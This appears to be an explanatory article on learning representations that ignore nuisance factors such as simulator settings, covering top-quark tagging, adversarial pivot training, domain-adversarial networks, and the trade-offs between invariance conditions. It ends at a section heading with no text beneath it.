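# Learning representations that ignore nuisance factors nobody has listed, such as simulator settings

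## Nuisance factors and what it means to ignore them

Invariant representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to build models whose answers stay the same when something irrelevant about the input changes. A *nuisance factor* is anything that changes the data but should not change the answer. Lighting is a nuisance factor if the task is to name the object in a photograph, and so is a simulator setting if the task is to recognise a particle. Particle physicists, cosmologists and roboticists often train models on simulated data because the simulator supplies the correct answers, and then use the models on real data, where correct answers are harder to get. Some nuisance factors are easy to list in advance, but there are others that nobody has thought of or knows how to vary. How much any training method can do about those is an open question.

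Top-quark identification at the Large Hadron Collider is a well-documented case. A fast-moming top quark decays into a narrow spray of particles, called a *jet*, but ordinary quarks and gluons produce far more jets, which form the background. Physicists train a classifier, called a "tagger", to tell the two kinds apart, and they train it on simulated jets because real ones have no labels. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, trained six taggers on about 9 million simulated jets. At a threshold that keeps half of the top jets, the best tagger, ParticleNet, lets through roughly one background jet in 156. A baseline that uses 15 hand-designed quantities lets through one in 47.

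Those are figures for simulated jets, and the collaboration calls its simulation a "useful, but limited approximation" of real data. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, describe how physicists use such a classifier. They count the events above a fixed threshold in data and in simulation, and infer masses or interaction strengths from the comparison. If the tagger accepts 50% of simulated top jets but 45% of real ones, the predicted count is too high. Physicists usually correct it with a *scale factor*, the ratio of the two efficiencies, which they measure on real jets of known origin. They can't do this for a hypothetical new particle, because there are no such jets to measure. A scale factor also corrects only the predicted count, and doesn't restore any performance the tagger lost between simulation and data.

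The ATLAS Collaboration estimated how large that loss might be by running the finished taggers on altered simulations. Among the five taggers that take individual particles as input, the stronger ones generally had larger uncertainties, although one image-recognition network had both weak performance and a large uncertainty. Uncertainty about the physics of the jets contributed more than uncertainty about the detector. The study did not establish why performance and uncertainty were correlated, and the collaboration considers the numbers too rough for a physics analysis. Still, Ghosh and Nachman note that modelling uncertainty is typically largest where an analysis uses subtle correlations in the radiation pattern, which powerful networks are good at exploiting.

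### Wrong settings and wrong simulators

Some of the mismatch between simulation and reality comes from a number with the wrong value. *Introduction to the Usage of Open Data from the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) gives two examples. If the simulation makes muon momenta 5% too large, analysts divide them by 1.05. If the simulated detector finds 95% of muons and the real one finds 92%, they weight each simulated one-muon event by 0.92/0.95.

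A *simulator parameter* is an adjustable number inside one simulator. In *Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection* (2026), a parameter $\nu$ rescales each jet's momentum transverse to the beam, $p_T(\nu) = e^{\nu} p_T(0)$, with nominal value 0 and an uncertainty of 2.5%. Raising $\nu$ by one standard deviation from its nominal value changes a jet's transverse momentum from 100 GeV to about 102.5 GeV. The experiment discards jets below 23 GeV after the rescaling, so $\nu$ also affects which jets are in the event. Models of the collision itself also have parameters, such as the coupling $\alpha_s$, the strength of the force between quarks. *Comparing particle multiplicity predictions* (2025) treats $\alpha_s$ as a tuned quantity with a plausible range and varies it by 0.001 to 0.002 in either direction.

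A *structural difference* is a difference between two simulators, or between a simulator and nature, that no setting of the first one's parameters reproduces. The standard example is the difference between Pythia and Herwig, two programs that simulate how the quarks and gluons leaving a collision radiate (the parton shower) and then bind into observable particles (hadronisation). As Chattopadhyay (2026) explains in *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Pythia orders the radiation by transverse momentum and forms particles with a "string" model, while Herwig traditionally orders it by angle and uses a "cluster" model, and no first-principles calculation favours either. Chattopadhyay fed the same initial collisions to both programs and asked which jet properties distinguished their outputs. With the shower alone, it was mainly the number of particles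 in the jet. After hadronisation it was jet mass and shape, and in the complete simulation it was a mixture, so deleting a single property would not remove the difference.

A parameter can be varied across a range, but two rival programs give only two samples, with nothing in between. Ghosh and Nachman call this second case a "two-point" uncertainty, and stress that nature need not lie on the line between the two points. They add that as long as physicists lack a complete list of the possible errors in their theory, some variation will be missing from the training. An *unlisted nuisance* is a nuisance factor that the training procedure neither records nor deliberately varies.

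### Representations, environments and spurious features

A neural network turns an input $X$ into a vector $Z$, called the *representation*, and predicts the label $Y$ from it. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a representation more broadly as any function of the input, possibly with added noise. Under either definition, the representation cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. It can only keep or discard information from the input, and the methods differ in how they select what to discard.

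Achille and Soatto also prove that, for a discrete label $y$, one can always write the input as $x = f(y, n)$, where $n$ is independent of the label. In theory, every such dataset therefore has a nuisance factor that accounts for everything in the input that the label doesn't, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to measure it.

An *environment* is a group of training data collected or simulated under one set of conditions. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) lists different laboratories, time periods and experimental conditions as examples; a Pythia sample and a Herwig sample would be two more. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes with the conditions. Researchers often illustrate this with coloured handwritten digits, where how strongly colour correlates with the label depends on the environment. In the versions that Federici,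 Tomioka and Forré (2021) built for *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, a model that uses only the digit does better on test data than one that also uses the colour.

Useful and spurious features are harder to separate in jets than in digits. Jet mass helps identify the particle that produced a jet. In Ghosh and Nachman's samples, the masses of jets from the W boson peak near the boson's own mass of 80 GeV, while those of ordinary jets spread widely. But jet mass is also one of the properties that differ between Pythia and Herwig. Because a feature can be both informative and simulator-dependent, the advice to "drop the spurious features" is less clear than it sounds.

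### Four levels of knowledge about a nuisance

What a method can do about a nuisance factor depends on what the people who train the model know about it.

1. Somebody has recorded its value for each example: $\nu = 0.01$ for this event, $-0.02$ for the next. Adversarial removal, in which a second network tries to recover the nuisance from the representation, needs this. The procedure of Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, takes triples of input, label and nuisance value. It needs the value only in training; when the model goes into use, the value stays unknown.
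2. Somebody can re-sample it at will, without naming it. A program can crop or recolour a photograph, or run a new shower on the same initial collision, and nobody has to say which quantity changed or by how much. Contrastive pretraining relies on pairs of this kind. In the method of Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors*, the model receives pairs of images and the number of factors that differ, but not which ones. Domain randomisation, which draws simulator settings at random from wide ranges, also belongs roughly here: somebody must be able to turn the knobs, though nobody has to note where they stood.
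3. Only a grouping into environments is available. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation on which one predictor is optimal in every environment, works from the grouping.
4. Nothing is known. Some methods try to split useful from useless information without any annotation. Zhu and colleagues count it in their favour that annotation takes effort and is often inaccurate or incomplete, though they also cite a proof that separating the factors of variation is impossible without some supervision or built-in assumption.

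These levels are only partly ordered. Anyone with recorded values can sort them into bins to obtain environments, but a hospital that knows which scanner made each image usually can't rescan the patient on another. One project can also involve several levels at once. A physicist may have $\nu$ for every event, know the string and cluster models only as "the Pythia sample" and "the Herwig sample", and know nothing about the errors that both programs share. A group label covers every difference between the groups, including those nobody has named, but nothing that the groups have in common.

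### Three kinds of invariance

"Ignoring" a nuisance can mean three things. Let $E$ be the nuisance factor or the environment, and let $e$ and $e'$ be any two of its values.

*Marginal invariance*: the representation has the same distribution whatever the nuisance.

$$P(Z \mid E=e) = P(Z \mid E=e')$$

*Conditional invariance*: the same holds within each class.

$$P(Z \mid Y=y, E=e) = P(Z \mid Y=y, E=e')$$

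*Predictive invariance*: a given value of the representation means the same thing for the label everywhere.

$$P(Y \mid Z=z, E=e) = P(Y \mid Z=z, E=e')$$

Marginal, conditional and predictive invariance are different requirements, as a small example shows. Suppose simulator A produces 50% positive cases, simulator B produces 90%, and the representation is the label itself, $Z = Y$. Marginal invariance fails, because $Z = 1$ for 50% of A's cases and 90% of B's. Conditional invariance holds, because in both simulators every positive case has $Z = 1$ and every negative case has $Z = 0$. Predictive invariance also holds, because $Z = 1$ means "positive" with certainty in both. A method that requires marginal invariance would therefore rule out a perfect representation.

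Two worse representations further distinguish the conditions. One agrees with the label in 90% of cases for each class in each simulator, and the other is always 1.

| Representation | Marginal: share with Z = 1 (A, B) | Conditional: share with Z = 1 among positives (A, B) | Predictive: share of positives given Z = 1 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = Y | 0.5, 0.9: fails | 1, 1: holds | 1, 1: holds |
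| 90% correct | 0.5, 0.82: fails | 0.9, 0.9: holds | 0.9, 0.988: fails |
| Constant | 1, 1: holds | 1, 1: holds | 0.5, 0.9: fails |

The constant representation is useless but passes two of the three tests. It would pass all three if the simulators had the same share of positives, a point *GRIT* (2025) makes about empty representations in general.

The clash between marginal and conditional invariance takes one line to derive. If conditional invariance holds, then

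$$P(Z \mid A) - P(Z \mid B) = (0.5 - 0.9)\,[P(Z \mid Y=1) - P(Z \mid Y=0)],$$

and the right-hand side vanishes only if $Z$ has the same distribution in both classes, in which case it tells us nothing about the label. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove the version for many classes: if the class shares differ and the class distributions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), no representation has both properties. They also restate an earlier bound that turns the clash into a minimum error. Marginal and predictive invariance don't fit together either. As *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) observes, the pair would make the whole joint distribution of representation and label the same in every environment, and then the shares of positives would have to be equal, which they aren't.

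Achille and Soatto's strict definition requires a nuisance to be independent of the label. By that definition, a factor that changes the share of positives isn't a nuisance, because here the name of the simulator is evidence about the label. In practice, people use the term more loosely. *Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation* (2025) works on a physics data challenge with six nuisance parameters. Three of them distort measured energies and momenta. The other three change the weights of events, and one of these scales the background. Physicists list it as a nuisance even though it shifts the proportion of signal in the sample.

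Papers often state the three conditions in terms of mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits we learn about $A$ by learning $B$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The conditional form $I(A;B \mid C)$ is the average number of bits we learn about $A$ from $B$ when we already know $C$. Marginal invariance is then $I(E;Z)=0$, conditional invariance is $I(E;Z \mid Y)=0$ and predictive invariance is $I(Y;E \mid Z)=0$. Federici and colleagues call these independence, separation and sufficiency. Achille and Soatto use "sufficient" differently, for a representation that has lost no information about the label. In the example with $Z = Y$, $I(E;Z)$ is about 0.15 bits if both simulators supply equally many cases, and it changes with the proportions. *Transitional Conditional Independence* objects to this use of mutual information because an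 environment is an index the experimenter chose, not a random draw, and nobody should invent a distribution for it. However, the proportions don't affect whether the information is zero, as long as every environment appears.

Which condition to aim for depends on how the data were generated. Federici and colleagues changed the coloured-digit data so that the environment affects how often each label occurs. No representation could then achieve predictive invariance, for the reason given in the middle row of the table, and only conditional invariance removed the error due to changed conditions without discarding the whole image. When they instead let the environment affect how often each digit occurs, predictive invariance worked and conditional invariance failed. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) argues that even predictive invariance is too strict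 where the mechanism that produces the label changes, and proposes holding only some relationships fixed.

### With and without data from the target

Researchers also divide the field by whether training uses data from the *target*, the setting where the model will be used. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives the usual definitions: *domain adaptation* trains on some samples from the target, typically without labels, while *domain generalisation* uses none. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, makes the same distinction. Training a tagger on labelled simulation and unlabelled real collisions is adaptation, while training it on simulation alone is generalisation.

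Unlabelled target data add nature as another environment, but one without $Y$. In adaptation, a researcher can check marginal invariance directly by comparing the distribution of $Z$ in simulation with its distribution in real data. The other two conditions can't be checked this way because they involve $Y$, which nobody has for the real jets. Yet marginal invariance is the condition disrupted when class shares differ between simulation and real data. They differ greatly for top quarks, since the ATLAS Collaboration trained on equal parts top and background jets, while background jets vastly outnumber the rest in real collisions. Domain generalisation, which has no target data, lacks even this check, and any invariance a model learns there comes from variation among the simulators that somebody chose to run.

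## Adversarial training that removes a recorded nuisance

Adversarial removal uses the recorded nuisance values to train a second network, the *adversary*, to predict the nuisance from the model's output. If the adversary does better than guessing, the output carries information about the nuisance, and training can penalise the model for that. The review *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020) credits Louppe and colleagues with the first use of an adversary against systematic uncertainties in particle physics.

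### The pivot algorithm

Statisticians call a quantity a *pivot* if its distribution doesn't depend on the unknown nuisance parameters. Louppe and colleagues look for a classifier $f$ whose score is a pivot:

$$P(f(X)=s \mid E=e) = P(f(X)=s \mid E=e')$$

for every score $s$ and every pair of nuisance values. This is marginal invariance, but of the final score and not of the whole representation.

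The classifier takes an input $x$ and outputs a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $y=1$. The adversary $r$ sees only that score. Its output is a probability distribution $r(e \mid s)$ over the possible nuisance values. If the nuisance has a few discrete values, $r$ is an ordinary classifier with one output for each. If the nuisance is continuous, $r$ can output the means, widths and weights of several Gaussian curves, which together make up a density. Each model has a loss:

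$$L_f = \operatorname{mean}[-\log p_f(y \mid x)], \qquad L_r = \operatorname{mean}[-\log r(e \mid f(x))]$$

Training adjusts $f$ to minimise the value $V = L_f - L_r$ and $r$ to maximise it. (In the paper, $Z$ is the nuisance and $E$ is this value.) Since $L_f$ doesn't depend on the adversary $r$, maximising $V$ over $r$ means predicting the nuisance as well as possible. The procedure is as follows.

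1. Train $f$ alone on the labels, in the ordinary way.
2. Draw a batch of examples with their nuisance values and compute their scores. With $f$ fixed, take one gradient step in the parameters of $r$ to raise $\log r(e \mid s)$. Do this $K$ times, with a new batch each time.
3. Draw another batch, now with labels too. With $r$ fixed, take one gradient step in the parameters of $f$ to lower the sum of $-\log p_f(y \mid x) + \log r(e \mid s)$.
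4. Go back to step 2, for as many rounds as needed.

In step 3, the first term falls when $f$ gives the correct label more probability. The second falls when the scores move to places where the adversary gives the true nuisance value less probability. The classifier may only have moved its scores to where the current adversary is wrong, so the next $K$ updates let $r$ adapt to the new scores. Once the score distributions coincide for all nuisance values, $r$ can do no better than output the overall frequencies of those values. For two equally common values, that gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

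A variant restricts the adversary to one class by averaging $L_r$ only over examples from that class, such as those with $y=0$. This gives conditional invariance for that class and leaves the other unconstrained. The variant suits searches for a new particle, where physicists test whether background alone could explain the data, because that test requires only the background's score distribution to be stable.

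### What the pivot proposition proves

The entropy $H(E)$ is the average of $-\log P(E)$ and measures how uncertain we are about the nuisance. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the input. Louppe and colleagues prove that if the minimax value of $V$ reaches $H(Y \mid X) - H(E)$, then $f$ is both an optimal classifier and independent of the nuisance.

The proof is short. Hold $f$ fixed. The adversary's loss is smallest when $r(e \mid s)$ equals the true probability of $e$ given the score, and this smallest loss is the conditional entropy $H(E \mid f(X))$. Against the best adversary, then,

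$$V = L_f - H(E \mid f(X)).$$

No classifier that sees only $X$ can push $L_f$ below $H(Y \mid X)$. And $H(E \mid f(X))$ can't exceed $H(E)$, since knowing the score never makes us more uncertain about the nuisance on average. Therefore

$$V \ge H(Y \mid X) - H(E),$$

with equality only if both limits hold exactly. The first makes $f$ optimal. The second, $H(E \mid f(X)) = H(E)$, holds only if the score and the nuisance are independent.

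"Optimal" here means the best classifier without access to the nuisance value; a classifier that receives the value as an extra input might do better. The proof also assumes that both models are flexible enough to represent any function they need. The paper contains no proof that the alternating updates converge to the minimax solution with a finite $K$.

The condition "if the value reaches" often can't be met, because often no $f$ is both optimal and a pivot. For the two simulators with 50% and 90% positives, a perfect score is optimal but not a pivot, and any change that makes it a pivot makes it worse. More generally, $f$ can't be both when the nuisance shifts the boundary between the classes.

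The paper's answer is a weight $\lambda$ on the adversary:

$$V_\lambda = L_f - \lambda L_r$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, independence from the nuisance counts more relative to accuracy. In the extreme, a constant score would do very well, since it contains no information about the nuisance or anything else. Louppe and colleagues point out that several solutions can tie for the minimum, because a gain in accuracy can be exactly offset by a loss of independence. The right $\lambda$ can't be derived from the theory and has to be chosen based on what the classifier is for.

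### Results on a toy problem and on W jets

In the toy problem, inputs are points in the plane. The negative class is centred on $(0,0)$ and the positive class on $(1, 1+e)$, where the nuisance $e$ follows a standard normal distribution. The positives are harder to tell from the negatives at $e=-1$, where they centre on $(1,0)$, than at $e=1$, where they centre on $(1,2)$. Louppe and colleagues first trained a classifier, without an adversary, on data covering the full range of $e$. Its scores still had visibly different distributions at $e=-1$, 0 and 1, so varying the nuisance in training was not enough to produce a pivot.

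With the adversary, the three distributions almost coincided. The decision boundary bent towards the vertical, which means the classifier's output depended more on the first coordinate, which the nuisance doesn't affect. The adversary's loss rose towards 1.419, the entropy of a standard normal distribution in nats. But the value $V_\lambda$ settled above the theoretical minimum, because no classifier for this problem is both optimal and a pivot.

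In the physics test, the classifier had to distinguish jets from W bosons (the signal) from ordinary jets (the background). The nuisance was *pileup*, additional proton collisions that happen at the same moment and add unrelated particles to the jet. The data had either no pileup or an average of 50 additional collisions. The adversary saw only background jets. Louppe and colleagues trained on 150,000 jets, tested on 5 million, and weighted the samples to represent 1,000 background events and 100 signal events. They judged the classifiers by approximate median significance, an estimate of how strongly an experiment could reject the background-only hypothesis after accounting for systematic uncertainty.

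Without an adversary, the significance peaked at 7, whether the classifier had trained only on jets without pileup or on both kinds. At $\lambda=10$ the peak rose to about 7.8. At $\lambda=500$ it dropped again, because the classifier lost too much accuracy in becoming independent of pileup. So giving up some accuracy can raise the significance when the final measurement includes the uncertainty. This case is favourable, though, because the nuisance had only two values, the classifier saw both in training, and Louppe and colleagues call the contrast extreme. They also cite results from a separate group as evidence that the method works on real problems. That group had already used it to make jet classifiers independent of jet mass, which is continuous.

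### Gradient reversal and the bound behind it

A year earlier, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) used an adversary for domain adaptation, with labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from a target domain. The nuisance is a single recorded bit that marks each example as source or target. The network consists of a feature extractor that computes the representation, a label predictor, and a domain classifier that predicts the bit. The domain classifier is the adversary and, unlike the one in the pivot algorithm, takes the whole representation as input. The label loss $L_y$ uses only source examples, while the domain loss $L_d$ uses examples from both domains.

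The feature extractor's parameters $\theta$ follow the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size. The minus sign before $\lambda$ is the whole trick. With a plus sign, the extractor would learn features that help the domain classifier. To get the minus sign out of standard software, Ganin and colleagues put a *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the domain classifier. On the forward pass the layer changes nothing. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by a negative number. One ordinary training step can then update all three parts together, with no alternation. In the image experiments $\lambda$ started at 0 and climbed towards 1, passing 0.46 after a tenth of the training, so that an untrained domain classifier wouldn't send noise into the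 features.

The motivation is a bound on target error that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. It measures the difference between source and target by how well a classifier can tell them apart. For a family $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers, the divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}} = 2 \sup_{\eta \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P_S(\eta(x)=1) - P_T(\eta(x)=1) \right|.$$

In practice, researchers train a classifier to distinguish source from target and plug its error $\epsilon$ into $2(1-2\epsilon)$. Perfect discrimination gives 2 and guessing gives 0. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow, the bound on the target error $R_T$ is

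$$R_T(\eta) \le R_S(\eta) + d_{\mathcal{H}} + \beta,$$

where $R_S$ is the source error and $\beta$ is at least the smallest total error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on source and target together. Domain-adversarial training lowers the first two terms. As a numerical guarantee it is weak: a domain classifier that is wrong 40% of the time already adds 0.4 to the bound.

The bigger problem is $\beta$. Nobody can compute it without target labels, and it depends on the representation, so training can raise it without anyone noticing. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on the number line. Source points are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0 and are labelled positive above $-1/2$. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labelled positive below $3/2$. The rule "positive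 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$" classifies every point correctly, so $\beta$ is 0. A representation that adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so no adversary can tell them apart. But the upper half of that interval is now positive in the source and negative in the target, and the lower half is the reverse. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one of the two domains, so its source and target errors sum to 1, and $\beta$ has risen to 1.

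Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a different upper bound, whose third term is the average disagreement between the source's and the target's correct labels. This term is zero if the same input always has the same label in both, and then matching the distributions and fitting the source is enough. In practice, though, the labels may disagree once the network has transformed the inputs, and unlabelled data can't show whether they do.

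Later theory also qualifies the original motivation. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) extends the bounds to a broad family of divergences and uses them to correct the original training method. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) questions the justification for a variant that trains without target data, as someone with several simulators and no real events would have to do. The original bound compares source with target, so it can't be applied without target data.

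Adversarial training has produced mixed results. Ganin and colleagues generated about 500,000 images of numbers from computer fonts and adapted a network to photographs of house numbers. Adversarial training closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between a network trained only on the synthetic images and one trained on labelled photographs. The effect was much smaller on product reviews, where they trained on reviews of one kind of product and tested on reviews of another. Accuracy rose in nine of the twelve pairs they tried, but never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

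The experiments on reviews also produced a result that seems to conflict with the theory. An existing method, which learns features by reconstructing inputs from corrupted copies, made the product types easier to tell apart than they were in the raw data, yet its features transferred better. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge the apparent contradiction, and found that adversarial training on top of those features usually helped a little more. Transfer evidently depends on more than how well the environments can be told apart.

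### Penalties that need no adversary

Training two networks with opposing objectives can be unstable, so several methods replace the adversary with a formula. One such formula, *distance correlation*, compares the distance between the scores of each pair of jets in a batch with the distance between their masses, after subtracting averages. It is zero exactly when score and mass are independent, so it also detects relations that an ordinary correlation coefficient would miss. In *DisCo Fever*, Kasieczka and Shih (2020) added it to the classifier's loss and repeated an ATLAS study on W jets. Their method matched the best adversarial networks and was simpler and more stable to train.

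The penalty doesn't remove the trade-off between independence and detection performance. *Variational Autoencoders for Anomalous Jet Tagging* (2020) applied the same penalty to a network that looks for unusual jets, with weights from 0.1 to 1,000. Independence from jet mass began to improve at a weight of about 100. At 1,000 it was very good, but the network had lost too much of its ability to detect unusual jets.

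Kernel methods compare the distributions of the representation directly. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a similarity function $k$, typically one that is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean}\,k(z,z') + \operatorname{mean}\,k(w,w') - 2\operatorname{mean}\,k(z,w)$$

Here $z, z'$ are representations from one environment and $w, w'$ from the other. If points are as similar across environments as within them, the result is zero. With a suitable $k$, it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Because it compares groups, it is less convenient for a continuous nuisance.

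Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, start from the mutual information $I(Z;E)$ between representation and nuisance. Because the network computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, $Z$ can't contain anything about $E$ that isn't in $X$. It follows that

$$I(Z;E) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid E),$$

and from there

$$I(Z;E) \le I(Z;X) - H(X \mid E) + \operatorname{mean}[-\log p(x \mid z,e)].$$

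$H(X \mid E)$ depends only on the data and doesn't change in training, so the other two terms form the penalty. One decreases as the input is compressed more. The other is the error of a decoder that reconstructs the input from $z$ and the nuisance value $e$. Since the decoder already receives $e$, keeping a copy of it in $z$ adds information without reducing the error, so compression tends to remove it.

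This is an upper limit on the leaked information, whereas an adversary gives only a lower limit. The leaked information is $I(Z;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid Z)$, and the best possible adversary has a loss of exactly $H(E \mid Z)$. A real adversary's loss $L_r$ is somewhat higher, so $H(E) - L_r$ is at most $I(Z;E)$. If an adversary performs at chance level, $Z$ could still contain any amount of information about $E$ that this particular adversary failed to find.

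### What a new classifier can still recover

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested how much this matters. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to remove the author's race, gender or age. All labels were balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", to predict the removed attribute from the network's representations.

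In the sentiment task, the attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, even though the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, which alone would suggest complete removal. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same messages.

| Main task and attribute | Attacker without adversarial training | Attacker after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
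| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only about a sixth for gender. On 166,000 messages not used in the adversarial training, the attacker did even better, at 59.7%.

The information remained even in the messages used in adversarial training, so the problem was not just a failure to generalize to new messages. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those messages and tested them on the other 10%, accuracies were between 58.1% and 64.3%. Part of the explanation may be rare words that are typical of one group but appear too seldom for training to change their representations much.

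Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train. Larger adversaries helped for gender and age, but not for race in the sentiment task. When Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries increased the attacker's accuracy to as much as 69.4%, compared with 60.6% for the standard adversary. This last case is the closest to a simulator setting that correlates with the label.

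Moyer and colleagues found the same on census data, where the task was to predict a financial label without encoding gender. Always guessing the more common gender is right 67.5% of the time. After adversarial training, a new three-layer classifier predicted gender from the representation with 88.8% accuracy, although the adversary used in training had done badly. The new classifier got 88.2% with an MMD penalty and 77.6% with their own information penalty, at about the same accuracy on the main task. The information penalty removed more of the gender information, but 10 points above guessing is still far from independence. The paper that introduced the adversarial method had reported much better removal. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce that result, and they say they may have accidentally tested with a stronger classifier.

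The same problem appears in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026). The adversary's predictions became steadily less correlated with the attributes during training, but a plain logistic regression could still recover a considerable part of the attributes afterwards. The paper names the adversary's limited capacity and the attributes' correlation with the prediction target as likely causes.

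Whether leakage is harmful depends on how the representation is used next. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) examined various methods for removing shortcuts, not only adversarial ones. Simple probes could read the unwanted attribute from the representation almost as well as after ordinary training, even where the classifier made fewer shortcut-driven mistakes. A classifier may ignore information in its input, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the classifier uses the attribute. But a new classifier trained on the same representation could bring the shortcut back. Leakage is easier to check with the pivot algorithm because it constrains a single score, and physicists can plot that score's distribution for each recorded nuisance value.

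*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for nuisances that the adversary never saw. It studies traces of camera and file settings in the representations of pretrained image networks. It added one linear layer to each frozen network and trained the layer against a linear adversary that predicted JPEG compression settings. The networks became less sensitive to those settings and to other kinds of metadata that were unlabelled during this training. Perhaps different kinds of processing leave overlapping traces. One shouldn't expect that of simulators in general, and removing their traces using an incomplete set of simulators is a harder test. A non-linear attacker might also recover information that the linear adversary missed.

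### The cost of equal predictions under different class balances

The second problem comes from the goal itself, so even a perfect adversary would not solve it. In the earlier example, 50% of simulator A's cases are positive and 90% of simulator B's are. If the representation has the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses it must call the same share $p$ of cases positive in both. Its error rate is then at least $|p-0.5|$ in A and at least $|0.9-p|$ in B, so the two rates sum to at least 0.4 whatever $p$ is. If $p$ is 0.7, the classifier is wrong in at least 20% of cases in each simulator. If $p$ is 0.5, it could be perfect for A but wrong in 40% of B's cases.

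*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this for groups of people, where equal prediction rates are called demographic parity. If two groups have equal prediction rates, their error rates sum to at least the difference between their shares of positives, whatever the algorithm or amount of data. By the same argument, if the prediction rates may differ by 0.1, the minimum in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.3. This is the trade-off that $\lambda$ controls. The bound weights both groups equally regardless of size, so if B supplies only a few of the cases, the average error over all the data can be low even when B's error is large.

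An adversary that forces simulated and real representations to match completely could cause large errors in taggers. If half the simulated training data is signal and, say, 1% of the real data is, the tagger's error rates on the two datasets must sum to at least 0.49.

Zhao and colleagues give a more general version that refers to the representation itself and also covers incomplete matching. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the labels differ between source and target by at least as much as the representations do,

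$$R_S + R_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2.$$

A closer match makes the second distance smaller and the minimum error larger. In the example with 50% and 90%, the distance between the labels is about 0.38, so a perfect match gives a minimum of about 0.07, which is valid but much weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound isn't always tight. In their example on the line, where both class balances are equal, the bound is 0 but the errors actually sum to 1.

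They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different proportions of each digit. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept rising. One would expect this from the bound, although ordinary overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve. Under either explanation, it is hard to know when to stop training, because detecting the peak in target accuracy requires target labels.

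The usual fix is to match the representations within each class. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that match the overall distributions "fundamentally flawed" when class balances differ, and works with the class-conditional distributions. This property, called conditional invariance, still allows the perfect representation $Z=Y$. It is easy to arrange with two simulators, because both supply labels. One option is to run a separate adversary for each class, as in the one-class version of the pivot algorithm. Another is to reweight the cases. If A's positives get a weight of 1.8 and its negatives 0.2, positives make up 90% of A's total weight, as in B. If the representation is conditionally invariant, the weighted distributions then agree, and the adversary does not penalize a good classifier.

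Conditional matching has its own limitation. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recalls a theorem by Chouldechova that applies when groups have different shares of positives. A deterministic classifier that makes any mistakes then can't have both equal error rates within each class across groups (conditional invariance) and predictions that mean the same thing in every group (predictive invariance). Even if a tagger's efficiencies are stable, an event it labels "signal" is less likely to be signal in a sample with less signal. Physicists can account for this if they know the proportions of signal and background.

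Matching is harder when the target is real data, because the real jets have no labels. One can estimate the class shares or use the model's predictions as provisional labels. Both depend on a classifier trained on the simulation, and if its errors differ between simulation and data, they carry over into the matching.

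## Adversarial removal when the listed simulators are incomplete

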